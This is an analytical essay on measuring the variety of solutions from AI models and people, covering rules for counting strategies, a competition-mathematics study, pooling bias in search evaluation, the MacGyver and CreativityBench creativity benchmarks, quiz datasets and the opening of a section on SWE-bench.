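- 6 × (9 / 3) and 9 × (6 / 3)
- 6 / (3 / 9) and 9 / (3 / 6)

Suppose an agent makes three attempts and gives (3 + 6) + 9, (3 + 9) + 6 and 6 × (9 / 3).

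| Sameness rule | Strategies that exist | Strategies the agent missed |
|---|---|---|
| Even subtle differences count | 20 | 17 |
| ModeBench's default rule | 8 | 5 |
| ModeBench's coarser rule | 6 | 4 |
| Different crucial steps count | 4 | 2 |
| Only the underlying reasoning counts | 2 | 0 |

The total of 20 counts 3 + 6 and 6 + 3 as different wherever they occur, so each of the three sums can be written in four ways. ModeBench's default rule ignores these differences in order, which leaves the eight solutions in the list. Its coarser rule also merges the three sums but still counts the five solutions that use division separately.

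The table's entry for the rule about crucial steps is based on the assumption that the crucial difference is whether the solver adds, multiplies before dividing, divides before multiplying, or divides by a fraction, which are the four lines of the list. A judge who considered the intermediate result crucial would count eight strategies, because the first operation gives a different number in every solution.

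Yang and colleagues' definition, read naturally, gives two strategies. One adds the three numbers, and the other multiplies 6 by 9 and divides by 3, in any order. The agent has used both, so it hasn't missed a strategy.

Each rule in this table only merges strategies that the rule above it keeps apart. Such merging can't increase the number of missed strategies, because a merged strategy counts as missed only if the solver missed every part of it. But it can increase the share missed. The agent missed 63% of the strategies under ModeBench's default rule and 67% under its coarser rule, because merging the sums combined two strategies the agent had found.

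### Fine rules and coarse rules

A fine rule preserves information. An evaluator who records all eight expressions can later merge them into two strategies, but one who records only "adds" or "multiplies and divides" can't recover the eight. Fine rules are also easier to write as a program, which gives the same verdict every time.

Fine rules can turn trivial differences into failures, much as a complete list of plans can consist mostly of reorderings. An agent that missed 17 ways to write a sum looks worse than one that missed two ideas, even though nobody would want most of the 17. Fine rules can also exaggerate variety, since an agent could produce all 12 versions of 3 + 6 + 9 and appear inventive without ever trying division.

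Coarse rules are closer to what people usually mean by a strategy, but they can hide differences that matter. At the extreme, a rule that compares only final answers treats every correct solution to the sum as the same strategy, so a solver that gets 18 can't have missed an alternative.

d'Aliberti and colleagues checked whether their own conclusions depended on the rule. For Python, the coarser version treats a factor and its partner as the same, so that 2 and 9 count as one choice for 18. Applied to each of the four numbers in the earlier example, it would cut the 32 modes to two.

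At the second difficulty level, storing old solutions had raised the number of distinct modes in eight answers by 0.431. Under the coarser rule, the gain was 0.075, and at the third level it fell from 0.419 to zero. Most of the added modes were ones that the coarser rule merges with a mode the model already used. With a differently worded prompt, however, gains of about half a mode remained under the coarser rule. Most of the results for the other tasks held up, so the conclusions about them are safer than those about Python.

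### Choosing the rule by its purpose

Whether two solutions are the same often depends on the purpose of the comparison, so examining the solutions more closely can't settle it. Li and colleagues asked a model where to shop for a wallet, and two of its four answers recommended the same brand for different reasons. The paper calls these answers meaningfully distinct. That is true for someone studying how the model justifies its advice, but a shopper who wants several places to look would count them as one suggestion.

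The differences that count should therefore depend on the claim. If the claim concerns risk, two solutions should count as different when they can cause different kinds of harm. If one of two snacks contains almonds, that is the difference that matters to someone with a nut allergy. If the claim concerns resources, two solutions that need the same scarce ingredient may count as one. If it concerns causal routes, two solutions should count as the same when they work through the same mechanism. Two brands of electric pump both fail to empty a flooded cellar during a power cut because they both need electricity, while a bucket still works.

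d'Aliberti and colleagues ran a test that fits this approach. They took four correct answers from a model, withdrew an option such as an ingredient or a colour, and checked whether any of the answers still worked. Storing old solutions during training raised the chance that one did by about 20 percentage points in Graph and 10 in PantryPlan, compared with the same training method without it. The change in training may have improved the answers in other ways too, so variety need not account for the whole gain. Still, the test gives a reason to classify snacks by ingredients when the worry is that one will run out. It gives no reason to prefer that rule when the worry is salt or price, and d'Aliberti and colleagues warn that an additional mode may be risky or costly even if it passes the checker.

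The main objection to choosing a rule by its purpose is that it gives the evaluator too much freedom. Someone who has already seen the agent's three answers to the sum could report 17 missed strategies or none, and find a purpose to justify either number. The evaluator can answer this by stating the purpose and the rule before reading the answers. If the purpose doesn't clearly favour one rule, the evaluator can report the result under both a fine rule and a coarse one to show how much the verdict depends on the choice.

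## Competition mathematics: measuring models against human solutions

Competition mathematics problems have no complete list of strategies, so Yang and colleagues compared four language models with a pool of 217 strategy families found by people. The 80 problems come from three American school competitions, the AMC 10, the AMC 12 and the harder AIME. Each model found fewer strategies than the human pool contains. The paper also concludes that models lag behind people in the variety of their reasoning, but the data support that conclusion much less strongly than the first finding.

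### Building the pool

Yang and colleagues chose some problems with many solutions on the Art of Problem Solving website and some with few. They left out geometry problems whose wording depends on a diagram. Of the 80 problems in the final pool, 13 have only one strategy.

Two pairs of human coders sorted the solutions to 30 problems. Each pair took a different set, and its two members worked independently. They settled their disagreements by discussion, and the team used the resulting scheme for the other 50 problems. Each family applies to only one problem, so "casework" on one problem is a different strategy from "casework" on another. The rule about critical reasoning makes the families broad, so the shortcut in Liu and colleagues' equations wouldn't count as a separate strategy.

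The two families for the problem about towers of eight cubes came from the two written solutions on its Art of Problem Solving page, *2019 AMC 10A Problems/Problem 17*, which also has several videos. The first solution arranges all nine cubes, and the second adds up three cases. According to a note on the second family, coders should include solutions that use a generating function, which counts arrangements by multiplying polynomials. That makes sense because only three terms of the product involve eight cubes, and they give the same subtotals as the three cases.

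### The prompts and the coders

Each model answered every problem under two prompts. One asked for a solution, and the other asked for multiple distinct strategies and defined "distinct". The second prompt didn't specify how many strategies to give, so each model determined when to stop.

Two AI coders, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash, then labelled the solutions. They received the problem, the families of human solutions and four worked examples. For each solution, a coder judged whether the reasoning was valid, matched the solution to a family or called it novel, and checked the final answer. GPT-5.4 therefore labelled some of its own solutions, such as the one to the tower problem.

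The coders disagreed on 184 of the 924 solutions, and humans made the final decision on those. Humans also checked a sample of the solutions on which the AI coders agreed. (In a few cases, the team revised the families after seeing the models' solutions.)

The paper reports agreement both as a percentage and as Cohen's *κ*, which corrects for agreement by chance:

*κ* = (*p*_o − *p*_e) / (1 − *p*_e),

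where *p*_o is the observed agreement and *p*_e is the agreement expected if each coder assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. A value of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Who was compared | Judgement | Items | Agreement | *κ* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human coders building the pool | Is this strategy present? | 180 | 93.3% | 0.865 |
| The two AI coders | Which strategy? | 924 | 85.4% | 0.805 |
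| The two AI coders | Is it valid? | 924 | 93.9% | 0.651 |
| The two AI coders | Is the answer right? | 924 | 99.6% | 0.950 |
| Humans and agreed AI labels | Which strategy? | 261 | 84.7% | 0.793 |
| Humans and agreed AI labels | Is it valid? | 267 | 99.6% | 0.958 |

The AI coders' *κ* for validity is low despite 93.9% agreement because most solutions were valid. Two coders who mostly answered "valid" would agree about 82.5% of the time by chance.

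The fifth row matters most for counting missed strategies. Humans chose a different strategy for 40 of the 261 sampled solutions on which both AI coders agreed. The coders agreed on 740 solutions, so if the sample is typical, humans would relabel roughly 100 of them. The effect on the totals may be smaller, since the new label is often a strategy the model had already used.

Some of the published examples also look doubtful. One problem asks for the area of the overlap between two triangles inside a regular hexagon. GPT-5.4 split the overlap into a central triangle and three smaller ones, then added their areas. Both AI coders and the final coding put this solution in the family for geometric transformations, but it doesn't transform anything, and the family for cutting the figure into simple shapes lists this split as an example.

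Another problem asks for the smallest *m* such that *m*⁴ + 1 is divisible by 17². One family of human solutions starts with a number *a* that works for 17, writes *m* = *a* + 17*k* and solves for *k*. A second family uses Hensel's lemma, a standard theorem that covers much the same calculation. DeepSeek's and Claude's solutions both use the form *a* + 17*k*, but the coders put both in the second family. This scheme can therefore count a model as missing a strategy that differs from its own mainly in whether it names a theorem.

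In a third example, the human reviewer called a solution novel partly because it showed more "mathematical creativity" than a similar one in the pool. Creativity is a judgement of quality, while the definition of a strategy depends only on the reasoning.

*Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) includes two prompts that would make a good test of such coders. The first asks for three solutions that use different methods, and the second asks for three that use the same method but present it differently, for example as numbered steps. A reliable coder should usually find three strategies in the first set of solutions and one in the second.

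### Nearly all correct, but fewer strategies

The table gives the results for the 80 problems. With the second prompt, a problem counted as solved if at least one of the model's solutions had the right answer.

| Model | Solved, one solution requested | Solved, several requested | Pool strategies found | Strategies outside the pool | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80 | 80 | 150 (69%) | 34 | 184 |
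| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79 | 77 | 128 (59%) | 24 | 152 |
| GPT-5.4 | 77 | 78 | 130 (60%) | 21 | 151 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76 | 69 | 100 (46%) | 10 | 110 |
| All four combined | – | – | 175 (81%) | 50 | 225 |

The four models found 50 different strategies outside the pool. Their individual counts add up to 89 because models sometimes found the same strategy.

The second prompt gave a model several chances to be right, but Claude solved seven fewer problems with it. Claude solved eight problems only with the prompt for one solution and one problem only with the prompt for several. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 4% of the time. In the paper's examples, Claude includes false starts and corrections in its answer, while GPT-5.4 gives a tidy summary. Yang and colleagues mostly used each provider's default settings and didn't give the models equal token budgets, which may explain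 part of Claude's low score.

Coverage of the pool also varied by subject.

| Subject | Strategies in pool | Gemini | GPT | DeepSeek | Claude | Any of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 37 | 78% | 68% | 68% | 73% | 97% |
| Combinatorics | 43 | 58% | 49% | 53% | 40% | 74% |
| Geometry | 53 | 64% | 53% | 49% | 30% | 72% |
| Number theory | 45 | 69% | 62% | 64% | 42% | 82% |
| Probability | 39 | 79% | 72% | 64% | 54% | 82% |

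According to the paper, the human advantage is greatest in geometry, where every model produced clearly fewer strategies per problem than the human pool contains. But the pool is also largest there, with 3.3 strategies per problem compared with 2.7 overall. The paper's average gaps imply that GPT-5.4 gave 2.0 strategies per problem in geometry and 1.9 overall, Gemini gave 2.4 and 2.3, and DeepSeek gave 1.9 in both cases. These three models were about as varied in geometry as elsewhere, so their larger gap there comes mainly from the larger human pool. Claude was less varied in geometry, with 1.1 strategies per problem compared with 1.4 overall.

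### Fifty strategies outside the pool

Of the 50 valid strategies that the pool lacks, 36 are in combinatorics and probability. In one probability problem, a person starts at 0 and tosses a coin eight times, moving up one step for heads and down one for tails. The goal is to find the probability that the person reaches position 4 at some point. The pool has four strategies for this problem, most of which count the successful sequences case by case.

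Gemini used the reflection principle instead. Swapping heads and tails after the first visit to 4 pairs each path that reaches 4 but ends below it with exactly one path that ends above 4, and vice versa. Nine paths end above 4 and 28 end at 4, so 2 × 9 + 28 = 46 of the 256 paths succeed. DeepSeek found another strategy outside the pool, a recursion that counts the successful paths from each position and number of tosses left.

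The reflection principle is a textbook method, so it was new only to this pool. The pool seems to have more gaps where people had posted fewer solutions. The 13 problems with one human strategy account for 15 of the 50 additions, or 1.2 per problem, compared with 0.5 for the rest. An evaluator who used the pool as an answer key would therefore make the most mistakes per problem on those with the fewest human solutions.

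### Running the models again

Yang and colleagues ran all four models three times on the 20-problem subset, which has four problems from each subject and 55 strategies in its pool.

| Model | Pool strategies after one run | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35 | 37 | 39 (71%) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 28 | 36 | 38 (69%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 28 | 34 | 35 (64%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 | 27 | 30 (55%) |

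The paper describes the gains from extra runs as diminishing returns. That fits DeepSeek and GPT-5.4, whose second run helped much more than their third. But Gemini gained two strategies from each extra run, and Claude gained more from its third run than from its second. Three runs are too few to show where any of the models would level off.

The paper also says that the union of distinct strategies rose from 144 to 167 and then 177. These figures add together the four models' separate totals, so a strategy that every model found counts four times. They don't show how many different strategies the models found between them.

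### One reply against many contributors

The human pool combines the work of many people, and nobody asked any of them for every strategy they could think of. Someone who solved all 80 problems in one way each would cover at most 80 of the 217 strategies, or 37%. All four models covered more than that with one reply per problem. A good human solver might also do much better if asked for several strategies, but the study has no data on individual people, so it can't show whether the models are more varied than such a solver.

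The pool's format may also widen the gap. Contributors had no time limit and little reason to add a third solution to a page unless it differed from the two already there. A model writing one reply can't build on other people's work in the same way.

A somewhat fairer comparison sets the human pool against the four models' combined work.

| Subject | Human pool | Four models | Found by both | Combined list |
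|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 37 | 39 | 36 | 40 |
| Combinatorics | 43 | 52 | 32 | 63 |
| Geometry | 53 | 45 | 38 | 60 |
| Number theory | 45 | 41 | 37 | 49 |
| Probability | 39 | 48 | 32 | 55 |
| Total | 217 | 225 | 175 | 267 |

The four models together found slightly more strategies than the people did. Of the 267 strategies on the combined list, the models missed 42 (16%) and the people missed 50 (19%). People were ahead in geometry and number theory, and the models were ahead in the other three subjects. Such a small overall difference could easily come from the coding, so it is safest to treat the two groups as about equal. The result also depends on combining the models, since Gemini alone found only 69% of the list.

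### Estimating what nobody found

The combined list can't be complete either. For the towers, it has only the nine-cube strategy and the three cases, but someone could also count them recursively. The top cube may be red, blue or green, so the number of towers with a given mix of colours is the sum of the numbers for the three mixes left after removing that cube. The coders would probably treat this as a separate strategy, as they did with DeepSeek's recursion on the coin problem.

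*Capture-recapture* gives a rough estimate of how many strategies both groups missed. Biologists use it to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back, and then make a second catch. If half of the second catch is marked, they infer that they marked about half of the lake's fish.

Yang and colleagues don't make this calculation, but their counts are enough for it. The people's 217 strategies are the first catch and the models' 225 are the second, with 175 in both. If *N* is the total number of strategies, the estimate is

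*N* ≈ (217 × 225) / 175 = 279.

The combined list has 267 strategies, so about 12 would remain unfound. Calculating each subject separately gives a total of about 281, with roughly half of the unfound strategies in combinatorics.

This method assumes that the models are as likely to find a strategy people missed as one people found. That is doubtful, because the problems and their solutions are online and, as Yang and colleagues warn, may have been in the models' training data. If the models learned from these solutions, they will repeat too many of the strategies people found, and the estimate of how many strategies exist will be too low.

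Some strategies are easier to find than others, and people and models will both tend to find the easy ones even without shared training data. This also increases the overlap and lowers the estimate.

The possible error is large. The models found 81% of the strategies in the human pool. If they found only half of the strategies that people missed, their 50 discoveries would mean people missed 100, for a total of 317. If they found a quarter, the total would be 417.

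The repeated runs also suggest that 12 is too low. They covered a quarter of the problems and produced two new valid strategies outside the pool. At that rate, two more runs on all 80 problems would find eight, without any new people or models. Coding errors can make the estimate too high if they label a pool strategy as novel. If both groups had in fact found ten of the 50, the estimate would fall to 267 and the combined list to 257.

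### Search engines and unjudged documents

Researchers who test search engines have a similar problem. They need to know which documents are relevant to a query, but a collection may have millions of documents, too many for people to read. *Bias and the limits of pooling for large collections* (Buckley, Dimmick and colleagues, 2007) describes the usual solution, *pooling*. Several search systems run the same query, and human assessors read only the top documents from each. The researchers then count every document outside this pool as irrelevant, although no assessor has read it.

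This can penalise a new system for finding relevant documents that the earlier ones missed. Yang and colleagues avoid the worst form of this error because their coders check unfamiliar solutions for validity before rejecting them. But their coverage figure counts only strategies in the pool, so Gemini's 34 strategies outside it don't raise its 69% coverage.

In *How Reliable are the Results of Large-Scale Information Retrieval Experiments?*, Zobel (1998) examined pools from TREC, an annual series of search-engine tests. He concluded that the pools were reliable for comparing systems but probably missed many relevant documents. They therefore overestimated recall, the share of all relevant documents that a system finds. NIST, the American standards institute that runs TREC, says in a summary of the study that the missing documents were spread fairly evenly across systems but very unevenly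 across topics. The additions to the mathematics pool are also uneven, with 20 in combinatorics and three in algebra.

Zobel's test of whether a pool is fair to newcomers works as follows:

1. Score a contributing system against the full pool.
2. Remove the relevant documents that only this system contributed.
3. Score the system again, as if it had arrived after the others built the pool.
4. Repeat for every contributor and average the changes.

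Zobel found average changes of 0.5% for one TREC collection and 2.2% for another. Buckley and colleagues used a stricter version that removes every document found only by a single research group, since systems from the same group often return similar documents. Changes of around 1% are no larger than those from using different assessors, so researchers considered these collections safe to reuse.

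A newer collection of about a million news articles gave a different result. Fifty systems each contributed their top 55 documents for each of 50 topics. One system built its queries from words in documents that assessors had judged relevant to the same topics in an older collection. It contributed 405 relevant documents that no other system had found. Without them, its score fell by nearly a quarter, from 0.266 to 0.202, though its original score was only slightly above the median.

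Buckley and colleagues traced this to the words in the topics' titles. Most systems rank documents with those words first. A large collection has enough of these documents to fill the pool, leaving little room for relevant ones that use other words. On average, a title word appeared in 60% of the documents the other systems retrieved but in 39% of those the unusual system retrieved.

The test can miss bias in the pool when all the contributors work in similar ways. On a collection of 25 million web pages, the average change was only 3.9%, but most of the systems had searched by title words, so few could have found what the others missed. Buckley and colleagues suspected that this pool was biased too, although no contributor's results had exposed the bias.

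### Leaving out one contributor to a strategy pool

To use the test on a strategy pool, an evaluator needs to know who contributed each strategy. Suppose one person posted the nine-cube solution and nobody else used it. Removing it from the pool leaves only the strategy that adds up the three cases. The person's coverage of the tower problem then falls from one of two strategies to zero of one, although the solution is still valid. Because problems have fewer than three strategies on average, removing one can change a score greatly, so only an average over many problems would be very informative.

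The published counts allow a rough version of the test on the combined list of 267 strategies. Removing the 42 that only people found lowers the human share from 81% to 78%, and removing the 50 that only models found lowers the models' share from 84% to 81%. Gemini found 184 of the 267, or 69%, including 34 outside the human pool. Even if no other model had found any of those 34, removing them would leave Gemini with 150 of 233, or 64%. The same calculation lowers Claude's share from 41% to 39%. Gemini's lead over Claude therefore doesn't depend on its own additions to the list.

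Pools are best suited to comparisons like this. According to a NIST presentation on pooling, the method likewise gives relative, not absolute, scores for search engines. It is reasonable to say that Gemini found about 50% more pool strategies than Claude under these prompts, but much less safe to say that Gemini can find 69% of the ways to solve a problem, because nobody knows how many ways there are.

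The small changes also don't show that the list is nearly complete. Four language models trained on much of the same text may miss the same strategies, just as search systems that all look for title words may miss the same documents. A better check would add a solver that works differently, such as a program that searches for formal proofs or a group of mathematicians who don't use the Art of Problem Solving website. If the new solver's overall score were ordinary but it found many valid strategies that no other solver had found, the list would be missing a kind of solution.

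## MacGyver: judging unusual uses of everyday objects

MacGyver is a dataset of 1,683 everyday problems, most of which call for an improvised tool. Every solvable problem has at least one reference solution, but human graders can also accept solutions that nobody listed. Graders can't check an unfamiliar use for a wine bottle line by line, as a mathematician can check an unfamiliar solution to a competition problem, so they often have to imagine whether it would work.

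### The candle problem

The dataset draws on the work of the German psychologist Karl Duncker, which appeared in English in 1945. In his best-known puzzle, people are given a candle, matches and a box of drawing pins, and asked to attach the candle to a wall. The standard solution is to empty the box, pin it to the wall and stand the candle on it. People find this solution less often when the box holds the pins than when it is empty and the pins lie beside it.

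Both versions allow the same solution with the same objects, so the difference must come from how people see the box. *Functional fixedness* is the tendency to see only an object's usual use. It resembles a mental set, in which the obstacle is instead a method practised on earlier problems.

The candle problem also has a practical advantage over MacGyver, where nobody handles the objects. Someone who tries to glue the candle to the wall with melted wax soon finds out whether it holds.

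### Building the problems

Tian, Ravichander and colleagues (2024) had the language model GPT-4 write the *MacGyver* problems in three rounds. One problem starts with a tall cookie jar that is too narrow for a hand. The available items include kitchen tongs, which solve the problem, and chopsticks slightly shorter than the jar. In the second round, GPT-4 adds a constraint to rule out the obvious solution, making the tongs slightly too short as well. In the third, it adds distracting items, such as a magnet and napkins.

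A solver could still tape the chopsticks end to end to make a longer tool. The text also doesn't rule out turning the jar upside down. A grader might call that the most efficient solution, or reject it because the question asks how to get the cookies out using the listed items.

Three checkers judged whether each finished problem was solvable and, if so, whether an efficient solution required using an object for a purpose it wasn't designed for. Cohen's *κ* was 0.67 for the first judgement and 0.77 for the second. Tian and colleagues discarded further problems that at least one checker found ambiguous or contradictory.

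| Type of problem | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Solvable, needs an unusual use | 1,073 | 64% |
| Solvable with ordinary uses | 233 | 14% |
| Unsolvable | 377 | 22% |

GPT-4 also drafted the reference solutions. A draft entered the dataset only if all three checkers accepted it. Otherwise, a person wrote a solution. For an unsolvable problem, the reference is an explanation of why the goal can't be achieved. A reference solution had to be feasible, but not necessarily the best or only solution.

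### Rolling out dough

In another problem, someone needs to roll out dough evenly without a rolling pin. The available objects are a silicone spatula, a full bottle of wine, a measuring tape, a clean cotton towel, a roll of kitchen foil, a two-litre water jug and a wooden cutting board. The accepted solution is to use the wine bottle as a rolling pin, and Tian and colleagues write that the problem requires this use.

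But the roll of foil is a cylinder too. A full roll might be firm enough for soft dough, while a nearly empty one is a cardboard tube that could bend. The problem doesn't specify how much foil is left, or whether the jug is round or has a handle that would get in the way. Tian and colleagues also show an answer that rolls the towel tightly into a cylinder. One grader might reject this because cloth is too soft to flatten dough evenly, and another might accept it as a clumsy method that works.

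This is why no complete reference can exist for such problems. A program could easily list the 127 possible selections of one or more objects from a set of seven, but it couldn't list everything a person might do with each selection. Unlike a planning task, the problem has no fixed list of actions. A bottle has a weight, a shape, a temperature and contents, and any of these may matter for some purpose. An object's properties can also change, so a vacuum-cleaner bag can hold other things when empty and serve as a cushion when full.

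Adding detail to the description would settle some disputes. A grader who knew that the foil was nearly used up, for example, could reject that alternative more confidently. But each new detail may also suggest another use, and the grader would still be predicting the result from text.

### People and models compared

Tian and colleagues tested people and seven language models on 323 of the problems. The 252 human participants lived in the United Kingdom and had not seen the task before. Each answered up to five problems, either giving a step-by-step solution or explaining why none existed. The paper reports an average of six answers per problem in some places and four in others. Four must be about right, because 252 people answering five problems each would produce only 1,260 answers, or 3.9 per problem.

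GPT-4 also answered each problem about four times, with differently worded instructions, while the other models answered once. Three graders then put every answer into one of six categories:

- a feasible and efficient solution
- a feasible but less efficient solution
- a correct explanation of why the problem is unsolvable
- a partly wrong answer
- a mostly or entirely wrong answer
- a mistake about whether the problem is solvable

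Average agreement between graders was *κ* = 0.71. The table shows the three correct categories for some of the solvers. Since no participant attempted every problem, the first row uses one randomly chosen human answer per problem.

| Solver | Efficient | Less efficient | Correctly called unsolvable | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 27.6% | 27.6% | 9.9% | 65.1% |
| GPT-4, one answer | 24.8% | 35.5% | 2.1% | 62.4% |
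| Claude 2 | 14.0% | 22.2% | 16.5% | 52.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | 11.6% | 24.0% | 5.6% | 41.2% |
| Best human answer | 72.8% | 15.2% | 10.8% | 98.8% |
| Best GPT-4 answer | 62.5% | 21.1% | 8.7% | 92.3% |

These models date from 2023, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems. Even then, one person outscored GPT-4 by only 2.7 percentage points, or about nine problems, which could easily be chance. GPT-4 gave feasible solutions more often than people did (60.3% against 55.2%). People scored higher overall only because they were better at recognising problems labelled unsolvable, so their lead depends on those labels being right.

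Tian and colleagues suggest that functional fixedness may explain why people gave fewer feasible solutions. Their data can't be used to test this because they include no comparison like Duncker's full and empty boxes. An evaluator could write two versions of the dough problem, one with "a full bottle of wine" and one with "a heavy glass cylinder". A higher success rate on the second would suggest that the bottle's usual use had hindered solvers, although the new wording might also raise the rate by hinting at the solution.

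### When a solution is "less efficient"

The label "less efficient" seems to imply that someone knows a better solution, and sometimes someone does. In one problem, a hotel guest wants to heat a pizza without using a microwave or touching the pizza directly with the iron. GPT-4 wrapped the pizza in foil and heated it with steam from a kettle. Human participants wrapped it in foil and ironed it, which Tian and colleagues consider more efficient. Here a judge can name the solution that GPT-4 missed, even if nobody has timed the two methods.

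In other cases, a grader may have only imagined the better solution. The study defines a solution as efficient if it has no unnecessary steps and is unlikely to be improved on with less labour or fewer steps. An answer can fail this test because it includes a pointless step, in which case the solver may have used the best strategy carelessly. It can also fail because the grader suspects an easier way exists but hasn't worked one out.

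The graders disagreed most often about efficiency. Tian and colleagues found that people who didn't know the best solution sometimes gave a poorer one full marks. The team therefore used the least favourable of the three graders' verdicts, so one vote for "less efficient" outweighed two for "efficient". This makes sense if the dissenting grader knows a better solution, but it lets one mistaken grader decide the result. Suppose each grader wrongly calls an efficient solution inefficient 20% of the time, independently of the others. A majority vote would mislabel about 10% of these solutions, while the least favourable verdict would mislabel 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%.

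On 49 of the 323 problems, the best human answer was feasible but less efficient, so no participant had found a solution that met the graders' standard. Anyone who says that a model missed a better solution to one of these problems would need to produce that solution, because neither the label nor the participants' answers contain one.

GPT-4's repeated answers provide better evidence. On the problems where it gave an efficient solution at least once, only about 40% of its answers were efficient, so it often gave a worse solution even though it could find an efficient one. In a separate test on 180 solvable problems, Tian and colleagues asked GPT-4 to list what each object could do before solving the problem. This raised the share of efficient solutions from 30.1% to 36.6%.

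### When a problem is "unsolvable"

Problems labeled "solvable" have at least one proposed solution, but an "unsolvable" label is correct only if no possible use of the objects would work, including uses nobody has thought of. A planning program can prove that a formal task has no solution, whereas the only evidence in MacGyver is that the checkers didn't see one.

One problem labelled unsolvable involves a flat tyre and a broken wrench. The driver has a stretchy belt, a blunt penknife, duct tape, a hardback book and a rusty pipe that breaks under force. One answer is to strengthen the pipe with tape and use it as a lever. The expected answer is that none of the tools is strong enough, which seems right for these five objects. However, the question is only how to replace the tyre, and the driver could borrow a wrench from someone passing by. Whether that counts as a solution depends on whether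 the driver may use only the listed objects, which the problem leaves unstated.

People can also miss a solution because they lack specialist knowledge. Participants failed a problem about protecting flowers from aphids, and one wrote that they didn't know how to repel the insects. GPT-4 proposed a spray made from crushed garlic. Gardeners also commonly use diluted soap, and the problem's list of items included dish soap and a spray bottle. If the checkers had known as little about aphids as these participants, they might have labelled the problem unsolvable.

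The published results suggest that some of the labels are doubtful. The best human answer was a feasible solution on 284 of the 323 problems, leaving 39 on which no participant's solution was fully accepted. But Claude 2 got credit for correctly explaining that a problem was unsolvable on 16.5% of the 323, or about 53. Unless the published table contains an error, graders must have accepted both a person's solution and Claude 2's explanation that no solution existed for at least 14 problems, and the counts don't show which verdict was wrong.

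The grading scheme handles such cases badly because it counts a working solution to a problem labelled unsolvable as a mistake about solvability, the last category. It would be fairer for graders to recheck the label whenever a model proposes a solution, and to test the solution with real objects if they still disagree.

### Newer tests with one preferred use

More recent benchmarks reduce the need for human grading by naming a single preferred solution. For *CreativityBench*, Qian, Ha and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.2 to describe 3,816 household objects, their parts and about 157,000 possible uses. They then chose an object, a part and a use for each of about 14,000 tasks, and built the task around that choice. For example, the tip of a key can cut open a taped box. A model scores only if it picks both the chosen object and the chosen part.

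Before adding other objects to a task, a language model checks that none of them offers a better solution, judged by accessibility, safety, how willing people would be to use it, and how common the use is. This check removes better alternatives but can leave worse ones that still work. For example, a pen that could also open the box, but less easily, could remain in the scene, and the model being tested would score zero if it chose the pen.

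| Model | Right object | Right object and part |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 62.5% | 25.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 52.1% | 18.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35.5% | 16.7% |
| Average of ten models | 51.5% | 19.1% |

Some of the four-fifths of answers marked wrong might still work in practice. Qian and colleagues had another language model rate the feasibility of the answers from 1 to 5. GPT-5.2's answers averaged 4.39 when it chose the right object and part, and 4.30 when it got both wrong, so many of its answers marked wrong may be workable alternatives. Qwen3-32B's ratings fell further, from 3.23 to 2.69, so its misses look more like real failures.

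The judge strongly favoured the preferred solutions over GPT-5.2's wrong answers, but it had received a written argument for the preferred solutions and no equivalent argument for the model's answers. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that the preferred solutions were clearly better. None of the ratings involved a physical trial.

Another version of the test gives better evidence about why models missed the preferred use. In this version, models had to request each object's description instead of seeing all the descriptions at once. GPT-5.2's score fell from 14.2% to 8.3% on a sample of the tasks. When it chose the wrong object, it had seldom requested the preferred object's description, so many of these misses came from a limited search.

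Qian and colleagues also gave 100 MacGyver problems to GPT-4.1-mini, a model from 2025. GPT-5.2 rated the solutions for feasibility, and the average score was 3.44 out of 5. The original study used human graders and different categories, so this score doesn't show how much models have improved since 2023.

*Advancing Creative Physical Intelligence in Large Multimodal Models* (Qian, Ha and colleagues, 2026) turned the same idea into 333 tasks with images. The researchers acknowledge that a task may have several solutions, but their main score counts only one object and part as correct. The best model without special training, Qwen3-VL-32B, scored 24.0%, and GPT-5.4 scored 19.2%. Training a much smaller Qwen model on other tasks from the same collection raised its score from 15.6% to 41.7%. The model may have become better at recognising what objects can do, or it may partly have learned which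 uses the collection usually counts as correct.

### Puzzles with a fixed answer

Other creativity tests avoid disputes about feasibility by using puzzles with one intended answer. The *Only Connect* dataset contains 618 of the quiz show's puzzles, known as walls. Churchill, Marx and Castro may look like a group of historical figures on one wall, but a group is wrong if the remaining clues don't form groups of their own.

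In *Large Language Models are Fixated by Red Herrings* (2023), the human contestants solved 285 of 494 test walls, while GPT-4 solved at most seven. When the researchers swapped groups between walls at random, which left fewer misleading links, GPT-4 solved up to 68.

Naming the connection between four clues is harder to score. An exact comparison rejects "Made from rubber" if the answer key has "Made of rubber". So even a fixed answer needs a rule for which responses count as the same, even if that rule only ignores differences in wording.

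*CresOWLve* (Ismayilzada, Cuomao and colleagues, 2026) collects 2,061 questions from the Russian quiz show *What? Where? When?*, in which teams of six have a minute to agree on an answer. It scores models both by exact wording and with a language model as judge. On the English version, GPT-5.4 at medium reasoning effort scored 17.8% by exact wording and 53.5% with the judge. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 51.3% and 76.0%.

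The judge receives the official answer and a list of known alternatives. Ismayilzada and colleagues argue that this reduces the risk of penalising unconventional but valid answers. It does so for alternatives on the list, but the judge's task is to match a response to a known answer, so it could still mark a valid answer wrong if nobody had foreseen it.

Expert teams have answered every question correctly at least once, so a wrong response is good evidence that a model missed an answer that people can find. But a correct response gets the same mark whether the model memorized the question from its training data or worked out the connection.

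## SWE-bench: tests that reject valid repairs

SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark for AI coding agents, asks an agent to repair a fault in a real program and then runs tests on the result. The tests come from one particular repair, and some of them reject others that work just as well, even though the benchmark has no list of acceptable repairs and in principle any repair that works can pass.

### From a past repair to a task

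*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) takes its tasks from the history of 12 Python projects on GitHub. Users of a project report faults or ask for features in *issues*, and developers propose changes to the code in *pull requests*. Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests and kept the accepted ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests without and with each repair, and kept only the tasks where at least one test went from failing to passing. This left 2,294 tasks.

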